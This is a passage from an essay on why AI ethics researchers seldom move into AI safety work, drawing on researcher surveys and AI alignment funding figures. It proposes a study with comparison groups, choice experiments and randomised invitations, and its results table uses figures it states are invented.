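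The surveys suggest that many researchers care about both kinds of harm. In the autumn of 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed authors from two leading machine learning conferences for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They invited 3,030 people, and 524 completed at least part of the survey. Respondents put bias in criminal justice and the failure of critical AI systems among the top five of 13 problems that companies and governments should manage carefully over the next ten years. About 68% wanted AI safety to have higher priority, compared with 47% in a similar 2016 survey, but the earlier survey defined safety differently and gave existential risk as an example. Zhang and colleagues described it broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following their operators' intentions, which are goals an ethics researcher could easily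 share.

Bausch (2023), in the blog post *Samuel R. Bowman*, quotes a later survey in which 36% of 480 language researchers thought AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. That is about 173 people in one sample from one field. Bowman estimated in 2023 that only a couple of hundred researchers worldwide were working on AI safety, so most of the 173 were presumably working on something else. Taking the risk seriously is evidently not enough to make most researchers change fields, whether or not they work in AI ethics.

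Changing fields is always hard, and that alone may explain why researchers stay in their own. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that disciplinary boundaries shape what researchers read, whom they work with, how they judge research and whom outsiders treat as an expert. Much of this would also change for a fairness researcher who moved into climate modelling. If this general difficulty explains why ethics researchers stay, they should move to AI safety about as often as they move to other fields equally far from their own. They should move to safety less often if the divide is what keeps them from moving.

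Safety jobs may also have been too few, or may have required different skills. If so, many ethics researchers would have applied and failed, and more would move as suitable jobs appeared, even if nobody's opinion of AI safety improved. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that its Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, so at least 92% of the applications failed. AISI promised another round that summer, but by August 2026 its *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme that year as unlikely.

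More jobs are opening up for experienced researchers. Resolution aims to employ 40 to 80 people within two years, and its founders say experienced researchers are in short supply, but they don't plan to recruit anyone who still needs substantial mentoring. These jobs would suit a theorist like Roth but not a new graduate in AI ethics.

Perhaps ethics researchers stayed in their field because nobody invited them to apply elsewhere. If so, a personal invitation should make a large difference, even from a safety group with a controversial donor. They are less likely to have stayed because they hadn't heard of AI safety. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, only 3% of respondents had never heard of AI safety as the survey described it, and 15% said they had worked on it. Two years later, Bowman had the impression that most language researchers didn't know the risk arguments. This is compatible with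 the survey, because people can know about robustness research without having met arguments about power-seeking machines. Since the open letters of 2023, few people in AI ethics can have missed those arguments.

Moral objections could still matter a great deal. Zhang and colleagues also asked about lethal autonomous weapons, and of the respondents who opposed other researchers working on them, 75% said they would avoid such work if their own organisation took it up, and 42% said they would resign or threaten to. The case was hypothetical, and AI safety is not a weapons programme, but the answers show that many researchers believe they would refuse work on principle.

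### A study that could separate the explanations

AISI could run a simple first test with its own records. It could count how many of the 800 applications came from people with papers at FAccT or AIES and compare their success rate with everyone else's. If many ethics researchers applied but few received awards, that would suggest a lack of places or of the right skills. If hardly any applied, the shortage of places could not be the main reason they stay in their field, though the count would not show why they had not applied.

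A fuller study would need a sample chosen before anyone knew who had moved. It could include everyone who published at least two papers in AI ethics between 2018 and 2022, whether or not they later left academia. The comparison group should be researchers with similar methods, seniority and locations who work on subjects with no history of conflict with AI safety. For example, a fairness statistician could be compared with someone who applies machine learning to medicine, and a sociologist of AI with someone who interviews users of ordinary office software.

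The study would then record how many people in each group changed their main research problem over five years. It should count moves to another field as well as moves to AI safety. The figures below are invented and use climate research as the other field.

| | Moved to AI safety | Moved to climate research |
|---|---|---|
| AI ethics researchers | 3% | 6% |
| Comparison group | 8% | 7% |

The ethics researchers were 3 percentage points less likely to move to safety than to climate research, while the comparison group was 1 point more likely. The shortfall specific to ethics researchers and AI safety is (3 − 6) − (8 − 7) = −4 points. If the only obstacle were the general difficulty of changing fields, this shortfall would be close to zero. With 1,000 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −7 to −1. With 250 in each, it would run from about −10 to +2, too wide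 to establish whether there is a shortfall.

A shortfall could still mean either that ethics researchers disliked the safety community or that they thought their own problem mattered more. Telling these apart would require a survey of both groups. Before any mention of a divide, which could suggest an answer, the survey should cover whether each person had considered a safety job, heard of a suitable one, received an invitation, applied or been turned down.

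Respondents would then choose between pairs of imaginary jobs with the same pay and duration. The survey would randomly vary the research problem, the funder, the job title, where the work would be published, whether the advertisement mentioned extinction, and whether colleagues would hear about the job. If 10% of ethics researchers accepted a job studying deceptive agents when Coefficient Giving funded it, and 30% accepted the same job when a government agency did, the funder would be an obstacle. If acceptance rose only when the research problem changed back to discrimination, they would be staying in ethics because they preferred its research problems.

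People don't always do what they say in surveys, so the team should also make a real offer. It could pick half of the ethics researchers at random and invite them to apply for a paid three-month visit to a safety group, mentioning extinction in only half of the invitations. If many of the invited researchers applied and later published on safety, while few of the others published on it, the lack of an invitation would have been an important barrier. The difference in application rates between the two versions of the invitation would measure how much mentioning extinction deterred people.

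The people most hostile to AI safety might refuse to answer a survey that a safety funder paid for. A science agency should therefore fund the study, and sociologists from outside both fields should run it. Some critics would still not reply, but their publications would show whether they had changed fields.
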